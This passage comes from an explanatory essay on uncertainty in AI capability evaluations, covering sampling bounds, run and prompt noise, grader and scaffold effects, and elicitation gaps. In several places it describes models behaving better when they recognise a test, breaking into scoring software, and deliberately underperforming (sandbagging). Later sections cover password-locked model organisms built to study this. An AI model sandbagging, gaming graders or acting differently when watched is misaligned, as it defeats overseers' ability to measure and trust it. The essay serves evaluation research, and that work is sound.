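The range from 30% to 45% applies only to these 40 tasks. To cover new tasks, the evaluator has to add sampling error at both ends. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a paper on how conferences match reviewers to submissions, does this by filling in its missing outcomes with the lowest possible values, then with the highest, and putting an interval around the two resulting estimates. The interval has at least 95% coverage in large samples. In the 40-task example, this method gives roughly 18% to 58%. The ordinary interval stopped at 44%, below the danger threshold of 50%, so six broken runs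 are enough to put the threshold inside the interval.

Evaluators can also use assumptions to combine results from several sources. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose incomplete records put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Three laboratories that tested the same model with different gaps in their data could combine their ranges in the same way. If the ranges had no value in common, the laboratories would learn that the assumption was wrong and that something about their setups differed.

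### Testing for rare behaviour

The 40 tasks measure whether a model can do something, but some dangers depend on how often it does something, such as sabotaging its user's work. Finding one bad case, or finding none, proves very little about that rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this point about aircraft software. If testers find a situation in which a terrain warning sounds too late, they know the warning can fail, but not whether such failures are rare enough to meet the required limit.

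In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion 10-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, they would need to have already seen it run for a billion. Anyone who claims much higher reliability than the test has shown is relying on what they believed before the test.

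The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose an AI agent sabotages one task in a million and its users give it ten million tasks a day. It would commit about ten acts of sabotage daily, but ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million test runs without sabotage. Testing on this scale is less impractical for AI than for aircraft, because many AI tasks take seconds and developers can run thousands at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of exception. By their formula, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if testers can check ten inputs a second.

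Fast testing shifts the doubt to the tests themselves, however. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main worry was becoming whether to trust the testing software and the program that checks the answers. If an AI grader can't recognise subtle sabotage, three million clean results are no evidence that it is absent. The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to achieve for AI than for a flight computer because attackers search for unusual inputs and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it.

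Developers who stack safeguards to get around the problem need to know whether the safeguards fail independently. If a model has three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to 1%, since an attack that gets past one safeguard may get past the others for the same reason. Butler and Finelli found a similar gap for flight software with three separately written versions that vote on each answer. The chance of failure in an hour was about one in 100 million assuming independence, but could be as high as one in 100 without that assumption. Independence was also false in the best-known experiment on it, which ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

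A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds the next time at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), again for someone who starts with no opinion. If a developer's evaluations have correctly cleared four models, the probability that they will be right about the fifth is 5/6, provided the fifth is no different in kind from the others.

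Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the classical principles to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They conclude that testing alone isn't sufficient for very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the critical parts work inside. For large AI models, this understanding is the scarcest kind of evidence, because developers train the models rather than design them part by part.

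### Safety margins

Engineers usually leave room for errors they can't rule out. A *safety margin* for AI means acting before a model's capability reaches the dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous at 50%, the developer might add safeguards at 35%. Barnett and Thiergart describe a version with two lines, a yellow one beyond which development continues only with extreme caution and a red one at which it stops.

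The formula from Bova and colleagues shows that a margin can make up for weak tests only if they are slightly weak. If the developer acts at a level *m* below the danger threshold, the probability that the alarm has not gone off by the time the model is actually dangerous is exp(−*k* × *m*), where *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. Reducing this probability to 5% takes a margin of about 3/*k*. The stronger tests in their example, with a sensitivity of about 2, need a margin of 1.5 levels. The weaker tests need 6 levels, which is impossible because the danger threshold is only 5 levels above the bottom of the scale. Even an alarm set at level 0 would fail to sound about 8% of the time.

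Margins also depend on how gradually things go wrong. An engineer can design a bridge for twice the expected load because strain increases with load in a way engineers understand. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally lacks both this continuity and a known source of stress. AI test scores may rise more smoothly than software fails, but if an ability appears suddenly between one model and the next, the first model to cross the yellow line could also cross the red one.

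### When the bounds are too wide

Critics of bounds usually complain that nobody can use them. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski recalls that the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected at a 1988 conference that clients need a single number and won't accept a bound.

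The complaint is serious for elicitation. If we assume nothing about how much the model would gain from better tools, any of the 28 failures could have been a success, so the success rate on the 40 tasks could be anything from 30% to 100%. The same method would give a range from the measured score to 100% for every model.

Manski replies that people can make decisions with bounds, and recommends the *minimax regret* rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million and releasing a dangerous model without them costs $1 billion. If the range includes the danger threshold, the most a regulator can regret is $10 million with safeguards and $1 billion without, so it requires them. The rule needs no probabilities, but if every model's range stretches to 100%, the regulator requires safeguards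 for every model, whatever the test results.

A bound is therefore useful only with an assumption about elicitation, and any such assumption is a forecast. A margin also depends on a forecast. A developer that acts at 35% because the danger starts at 50% is predicting that better tools, and any progress before the next test, will add no more than 15 points. The developer should state that prediction openly as a forecast about a later re-test, so that it can be scored.

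Littlewood and Strigini similarly thought that engineers should still express their doubts as probabilities, including doubts about their assumptions. They disagreed with people who used their result to argue that aircraft software could be certified without a reliability figure because nobody could prove one. An evaluator could likewise give a probability that each row in the table of broken runs is true.

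## Variation across seeds, prompts and test software

Suppose the developer runs the same model on the 40 tasks again a week later and it solves 15 instead of 12. Run-to-run randomness may explain the difference, but so may a change to the prompt, the scaffold, the computers running the test or the automated grader. An interval can allow for these effects only if the evaluator has some idea of their size.

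### What repeated runs can remove

The square root of Miller's variance formula gives the standard error of a score on *n* tasks with *K* runs of each:

standard error = √((between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*).

If the model has a fixed chance *pᵢ* of solving task *i*, the between-task variance is the variance of these chances. It is large when a test mixes easy tasks with ones the model almost never solves. The within-task variance is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is largest when the model solves every task about half the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the between-task variance data noise and the within-task variance prediction noise.

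In the 40-task example, suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and no chance of solving the other 20. Its average success rate is 30%, the between-task variance is 0.09 and the within-task variance is 0.12.

| Runs of each task | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | ±14.2 |
| 4 | 5.5 | ±10.7 |
| 8 | 5.1 | ±10.0 |
| Infinitely many | 4.7 | ±9.3 |

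Eight runs per task provide most of the narrowing that repetition can. With about the same amount of computing, the developer could run 320 different tasks once each, which would shrink the interval to ±5.0 points, but someone would first have to write 280 more tasks.

The two variances add up to 0.21, the same variance that the ordinary formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives (0.3 × 0.7). So the ordinary interval from a single run already includes run-to-run randomness, and an evaluator who adds it separately counts it twice.

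The opposite mistake is to count only the variation between reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several tests that do this, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, which measure AI research skills. OpenAI's reports on its own models also do this, and warn that it can make intervals too narrow. In the 40-task example with eight runs, this method would give ±3.8 points instead of ±10.0.

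Evaluators should measure run-to-run noise on each task separately. Given five runs of 100 tasks, Wang calculates the spread of the five results on each task and averages over the tasks. Using the spread of the five overall scores gives a very rough estimate, because it relies on only five numbers. In a simulation with coin-flip results, Wang's method made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

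### How much scores move between runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small models on mathematics problems with different seeds. One of their tests, AMC'23, has 40 questions. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of a model's score was mostly between 3 and 6 points, in line with the 5.5 points the formula gives for the invented test. On AIME'24, which has 30 questions, the standard deviation reached 8.9 points.

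Noise of this size can look like progress. Several teams had reported improving one small model with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and one team reported gains of 10% to 15%. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests with several seeds, most of the retrained versions showed no meaningful improvement.

Scores vary less from run to run on larger tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents on 500 software engineering tasks, with ten runs for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.7 to 1.8 points, mainly because the test had so many tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 5.3 points on 40 tasks. For one model that scored 34.4%, run-to-run randomness made up half of the variance in the ordinary interval.

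Even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, rounding errors and the way servers batch requests cause differences between runs, and the scores varied about as much as before. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" it. The model put its change in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but succeeded in the second. A temperature of zero can also lower the score. One model dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chooses this setting for repeatability may understate a danger.

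Results on hacking tests can vary just as much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes gave two unnamed models sets of hacking puzzles. On Intercode, a set of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 49% of them, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 57%. In the invented example, the outcome is similarly uncertain on half of the tasks. In the exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts, and another five made little difference.

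The noise depends on how many tasks are at the edge of the model's ability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding test five times with a mid-range model, which was chosen because it was likely to be inconsistent, and 16 of the 32 test cases had mixed results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra attempted each of 50 computer-use tasks five times. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, never fully solved six, and had mixed results on only two. Repeating that test would hardly narrow an interval for new tasks, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

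### Prompt wording or bad grading?

In early research, prompt wording looked like a much bigger problem than seeds. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that formatting alone could move accuracy by 76 points, a result Messing cites.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the variation across prompts comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each benchmark. One common grading method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, scores from a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions varied about as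 little as those from the language model.

Messing found a similar artifact in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they hit a length limit. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%.

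The average score can stay steady across prompt wordings even when the marks on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only 52% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 wordings. Gains on some questions must have largely cancelled out losses on others, which kept the average steady.

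However, *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing a test's inputs without changing their meaning can lower scores by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variance in performance. Hua and colleagues tested models only on answering questions, not as agents that work through many steps.

In the hacking exercise, Seah and colleagues compared their standard prompt with one that asked for explicit reasoning and one that included a worked example. On Intercode, one model's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and the other's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The largest drop, 5.7 points, is close to the highest standard deviation between repeated attempts with the same prompt, 5.5 points. If the grader only checks for a hidden string, as is usual for such puzzles, the drops did not come from misreading the models' answers.

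More tasks don't reduce a prompt effect. If scores under different reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator uses *V* wordings, then

variance of the score = sampling variance + 5² ÷ *V*.

If the 40-task example uses only one prompt wording, accounting for the prompt effect widens the interval from ±14 to ±17 points. With 400 tasks and one wording, the ordinary formula gives ±4.5 points, but an honest interval is still about ±11. Intervals that ignore the prompt effect would contain the true score 89% of the time with 40 tasks but only 59% with 400, so the larger test would be more misleading.

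Using several wordings does not have to take more compute. Eight runs of the 40 tasks with one wording give an interval of ±14 points, while eight runs with a different wording each time give about ±11. The ±11 interval is for the average score across wordings, but an attacker would look for the wording that scores highest.

### Automated graders

When language models grade the answers, the choice of grader can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Messing had three models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe answers. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself.

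Going from one grader and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many gradings. A design with three graders, five wordings and eight repeats required 120 times as many gradings as the original and reduced the error by only a further 5%. Adding graders is therefore much better than repeating gradings with the same one.

As with prompts, a bigger test makes the problem worse. Messing also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. Nominal 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

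Mechanical checks avoid differences of opinion. In *AgentLens*, which combined a mechanical check with marks from an AI grader, most of the run-to-run variance came from whether the agent finished the task, not from the grader. But a mechanical check can make the same mistake every time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent writes a faulty program to probe software for flaws. The program crashes, the agent blames the software, and the test credits the agent with finding a flaw that exists only in the agent's own code.

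### Scaffolds and computers

Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, by 17 models in six scaffolds. Some scaffolds suited particular models better than others, an effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published intervals reflected only the variation between reruns of its 89 tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing added the variation from tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for every pair. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which covers a later version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 80.5% in the benchmark's own.

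Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of memory and processor limits, with the same model and scaffold. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Strict limits shut down programs that briefly used too much memory, and removing the limits cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 0.5%. But most of the gain came from methods that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages, so looser limits made the test easier as well as more reliable. On 227 problems from another coding test, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. The Terminal-Bench team has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0.

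Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points. Some of that variation was probably due to chance. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, five such averages would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines.

Some tasks are broken. Snorkel AI reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repairs, because outside software had changed, the limits were too tight or the instructions didn't match the checks. In the hacking exercise, an automated scan flagged failed internet access in nearly all of about 40 hard tasks but in very few easy ones. The missing access may have caused the failures, which would mean the scores were too low, but a model that is stuck may also be more likely to try the internet.

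### METR's change of platform

METR had to deal with platform effects when it moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. In January 2026 it published time horizons for five models that had attempted the same tasks on both. The figures are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
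|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) |
| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) |

METR also compared each model's scores task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. If the platforms were equivalent and the five comparisons independent, the chance of two or more significant results would be about 2%. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, worked slightly better for these two models. But when METR ran them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its newer set of tasks, the platforms gave nearly the same horizons, with o3 at 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The effect seems modest and seems to depend on the tasks.

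Every Inspect estimate is well inside the Vivaria interval for the same model, but this doesn't rule out a real difference between the platforms. METR's bootstrap resamples task families and tasks as well as runs, so the intervals also allow for a change of tasks. Both platforms used the same tasks, so the intervals are too wide for this comparison. METR notes that the bootstrap overstates run-to-run variance for this reason.

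Suppose the model in the 40-task example makes eight runs on each of two platforms and scores 30% on one and 38% on the other. Each score has an interval of about ±10 points, so each interval contains the other score. But the run-to-run standard error is only about 1.9 points for each score and 2.7 for the gap between them. The interval for the gap on these 40 tasks is therefore about 8 ± 5 points, which excludes zero.

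### Are these errors small?

On a test of 40 tasks, each of these effects is usually smaller than the sampling error, but together they can change the conclusion. In the example, the standard error from a single run is 7.2 points. Adding a scaffold effect of 3.5 points and a prompt effect of 5 points, assuming they are independent, raises it to 9.5. The interval around 30% then reaches almost 49%, just below the danger threshold of 50%. Another independent effect of 4 points from the grader would move the upper end of the interval past the threshold. These effect sizes come from different tests or are invented, so a developer would need to measure them on its own test.

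On a large test, the scaffold and prompt effects add more uncertainty than sampling does. With 500 tasks and a 30% score, sampling error alone gives an interval of ±4 points, and including the scaffold and prompt effects widens it to about ±13. At the same score, the standard error from sampling equals the 5-point prompt effect at 84 tasks and the 3.5-point scaffold effect at about 170 tasks.

Differences in set-up matter more when an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks, because much of the task error cancels out but the effect of a different set-up doesn't. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on coding benchmarks unless the set-ups are known to match.

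Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the prompts, graders and settings before the evaluator spends the main budget. In Messing's tests, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. The choice of grader was most often one of them, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less. A pilot can't detect a mistake that every version of the test shares, such as a broken task, so someone also has to read the model's transcripts.

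## Capability that testing fails to elicit

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training, or a larger computing budget. This gap can only lower a score, whereas the seed, the prompt and the choice of machine can raise or lower it. Bova and colleagues build this one-sided error into their mathematical model.

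An ordinary interval is therefore in the wrong place as well as too narrow. Suppose better elicitation would add between 0 and 20 points to the 30% score in the 40-task example. This extra uncertainty is all above the score, but an evaluator who allows for it by widening the interval from ±14 to ±34 points gets a range from below zero to 64%. The upper end is high enough, but there is no reason to think that a model that solved 12 of 40 tasks has a true success rate near zero.

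### Errors that push the score up

Leaked answers and faulty graders cause the opposite error by inflating the score. If the model solved 12 of 40 tasks, but three of them only because it had seen the answers in training, its real score is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%.

The two errors may not cancel out. Inflation can affect at most the 12 successes, and an evaluator can check for it by reading all 12 transcripts or writing fresh tasks to see whether the score holds up. Missed capability is somewhere among the 28 failures and is harder to find, because the transcript of a failure often doesn't show what a better tool would have changed. A lower score increases this imbalance, since it leaves fewer successes that could be inflated and more failures that could conceal capability.

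Hacking tests are an awkward case because, as *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* points out, the skill they measure is finding and exploiting weaknesses in the surroundings. A model that breaks into the scoring software hasn't solved the task, but it has shown that it can break into software, so an evaluator who simply deletes the result loses evidence of a dangerous capability.

Graders can also miss real successes. The grader in *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, checks for one security outcome per task, so it can miss an attack with a different result.

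### Early estimates

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed existing techniques for improving models after training. They compared the techniques by compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the technique.

For example, one team had a small model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and trained a second copy to pick the best. Together they beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was at least 26. Training the second copy took about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, although answering each question then took about 200 times as much as before. Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training typically took less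 than 1% as much computing as the original.

These multiples are hard to convert into points on a test. If extra training compute barely helps on a benchmark, even a modest improvement corresponds to an enormous compute-equivalent gain. One combination of techniques had an estimated gain of 1.2 million times on a maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their estimates look implausibly high. They also took their numbers from the papers that introduced the techniques, and the researchers who wrote those papers had an incentive to choose tests that showed large gains.

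METR (2024) measured gains in percentage points on 195 fairly easy tasks that did not focus on dangerous skills. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's training raised that to 30%. METR then raised it to 38% with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The 30% and 38% scores each had an interval of ±6 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

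METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to add much capability to a model that its developer has already trained competently to act as an agent. METR may have overestimated the gains, since it picked some tasks because a similar agent could already do them. It may also have underestimated them, since it could only fine-tune the model through OpenAI's limited public service. Scaffolds can also lower performance, as two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

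METR had allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point its agents' scores had levelled off. That result has not lasted.

### The computing budget

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular published in March 2026. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

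Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model in the 40-task example would need about 13 times the budget to go from 30% to the 50% danger threshold.

An attacker could easily afford a run at AISI's limit, which cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An evaluator has to pay for many runs, because a reliable score takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

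In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens outside hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five other benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task and the same simple scaffold. They then compared scores at the budgets that published tests normally use with scores at much larger ones.

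| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
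| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within a small budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

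On AISI's suite of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. The models date from April 2025 to April 2026, and newer ones may well gain more.

A test with a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model could complete one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

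The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. A developer that assumed the gap between the two budgets was the same for this year's model as for last year's would probably have underestimated it.

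### Repeated attempts

A user who can retry tasks gets more from a model than its average score suggests, but how much more depends on how its successes are spread over the tasks. The model in the earlier example has a 60% chance on each of 20 tasks and no chance on the other 20, so it averages 30% on a single attempt. With five independent attempts per task, it solves each of the first 20 at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, so it solves about 49.5% of the 40 tasks on average. A model with a 30% chance on every task has the same single-attempt average, but with five attempts it solves 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the tasks on average.

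McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within one attempt. The gain over the first answer alone ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't.

A realistic test should provide only the feedback that an attacker would have. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out for weeks. The 9.3 points may also be inflated, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even though the model had no way to identify the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

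### Scaffolds and further training

*AgentXploit* compares the effects of budget and scaffold. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, succeeded on 38.4% of its tasks with the default token limit and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. AgentXploit, a scaffold built for this kind of work, reached 59.3%, compared with 46.3% for Codex with the same limit per task. The larger budget added about 8 points and the specialised scaffold another 13.

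Some gaps have been far larger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in the company's own test, so the difference between testers was about ten times the difference between models. The post also reports that outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. It says that Meta's model was not dangerous, but that Meta's tests had not shown this. The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, so they are evidence of how large the gap can get but weak evidence of its usual size.

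Further training can close part of the gap. The Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice for developers to keep test-only versions of their models, with fewer refusals and sometimes with extra training in the skill of concern. It is not always clear whether such training reveals an ability or adds one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes to call it elicitation if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and creation if it extends the range of behaviour the model can produce. A higher score after training doesn't show which has happened.

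For a safety decision, the effort needed to teach a model a missing skill probably matters more than whether that teaching is called elicitation. If an attacker could do it with little effort, the developer has to count the skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines full elicitation by the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that there is always some way to raise a score further, so there is no obvious place to stop. It considers a rule of making more effort than the attacker cautious but probably excessive. The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends on who is assumed to be using the model, and with how much money and skill.

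### Models with a known hidden skill

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's capability an elicitation method has missed. Researchers address this by building models with a hidden skill that they can measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the score with the password, so they can measure how close an elicitation method gets to it without the password.

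In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made the skill harder to recover. The models had to find a security flaw in a short piece of code. On the hard half of the test set, the original model found about 71% of the flaws, and a weaker model, standing in for a human overseer, found about 8%. They then trained the original model to report the easy flaws but not the hard ones. A perfect elicitation method would bring its score on the hard flaws back to about 71%.

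They tried to recover the skill in several ways:

- showing the model a worked example;
- having the weaker model question it for ten rounds;
- adding random noise to its weights;
- training it further, either on unrelated conversations or on the weaker model's answers to the same task.

Further training, even on unrelated text, revealed the hidden skill in password-locked models, and these models were only partly resistant to prompting. Finke and colleagues' new model resisted prompting and partly resisted further training. They had trained it against some of the methods used to test it, and they say that new or stronger methods may work better.

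How much of a hidden skill a method recovers depends on how the researchers hid it as well as on how good the method is. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests one model with an ordinary password lock and another whose internal representations also change when the password is missing, which should make the skill harder to reach. Writing the start of the model's reply, without the password or any training, recovered part of the skill.

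A method that recovers 90% of a locked skill may not recover 90% of the capability that testing misses in an ordinary model. The 2024 password study gives some reasons. The researchers had trained their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, so the skill may have been unusually easy to elicit. The method also covers only skills that some prompt could elicit, which excludes those that need new tools or more training. These experiments are more useful for ruling methods out, because an evaluator shouldn't trust a technique that fails to recover a skill that is easy to elicit. A model might also underperform on purpose, and no statistical analysis of its scores can rule that out.

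### Can the gap have a distribution?

If evaluators knew how large elicitation gaps usually are, they could treat the gap like any other source of error. One side of this dispute would estimate it from how much earlier models gained between release and a later re-test, which is the kind of record conformal prediction needs. The Frontier Model Forum says this may be possible for models only a small step beyond their predecessors, but recommends new experiments for larger jumps.

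One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to elicit much of the capability that is easy to reach. On this view, evaluators can roughly bound the gap on messy real-world tasks by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on them as on the kinds of task it was trained on.

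Others reply that the next method of improving a model may not resemble the last. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that if a model's weights are public, its developer would have to anticipate every method the machine learning research community might find, and no test team can match that community. Redwood still wants developers to forecast improvements and to repeat their tests as methods advance.

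Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted such a forecast in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, using the techniques in Davidson's survey and a few others. They estimated that improvements after training were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute per year. Their estimate ranged from about fourfold to fortyfold depending on how well they assumed the techniques combine. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously, and warn that past techniques may not be representative of future ones.

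The record so far favours the sceptics on new methods. A developer that fitted a distribution to METR's results in 2024 would have given almost no weight to gains from larger token budgets, since scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Two years later, models were still improving at 50 million. But once a method is known, its effect can be quite regular, as with the steady gain per doubling on AISI's hacking tasks. Evaluators can measure that curve on the model they are testing and extend it a little way with some confidence, but any distribution for methods that nobody has invented yet is a judgement.

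Companies mostly don't state that judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% on this point for saying that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments. The graders wanted a forecast of the improvements, or at least the size of the safety buffer.

The disagreement could narrow with better data, which would require somebody to keep old models available, unchanged, and re-test them every few months on private tasks with the best methods of the day. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a related experiment for coding agents. It holds the model fixed and expands the scaffold in steps. The model starts with no tools, then can run tests, then search for code, and finally write tools and keep them for later rounds. The experiment measures whether each step lets the model solve tasks it could not solve at the previous step,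 rather than the same tasks sooner. If no step does, testing the model alone misses no capability that those scaffolds would elicit.

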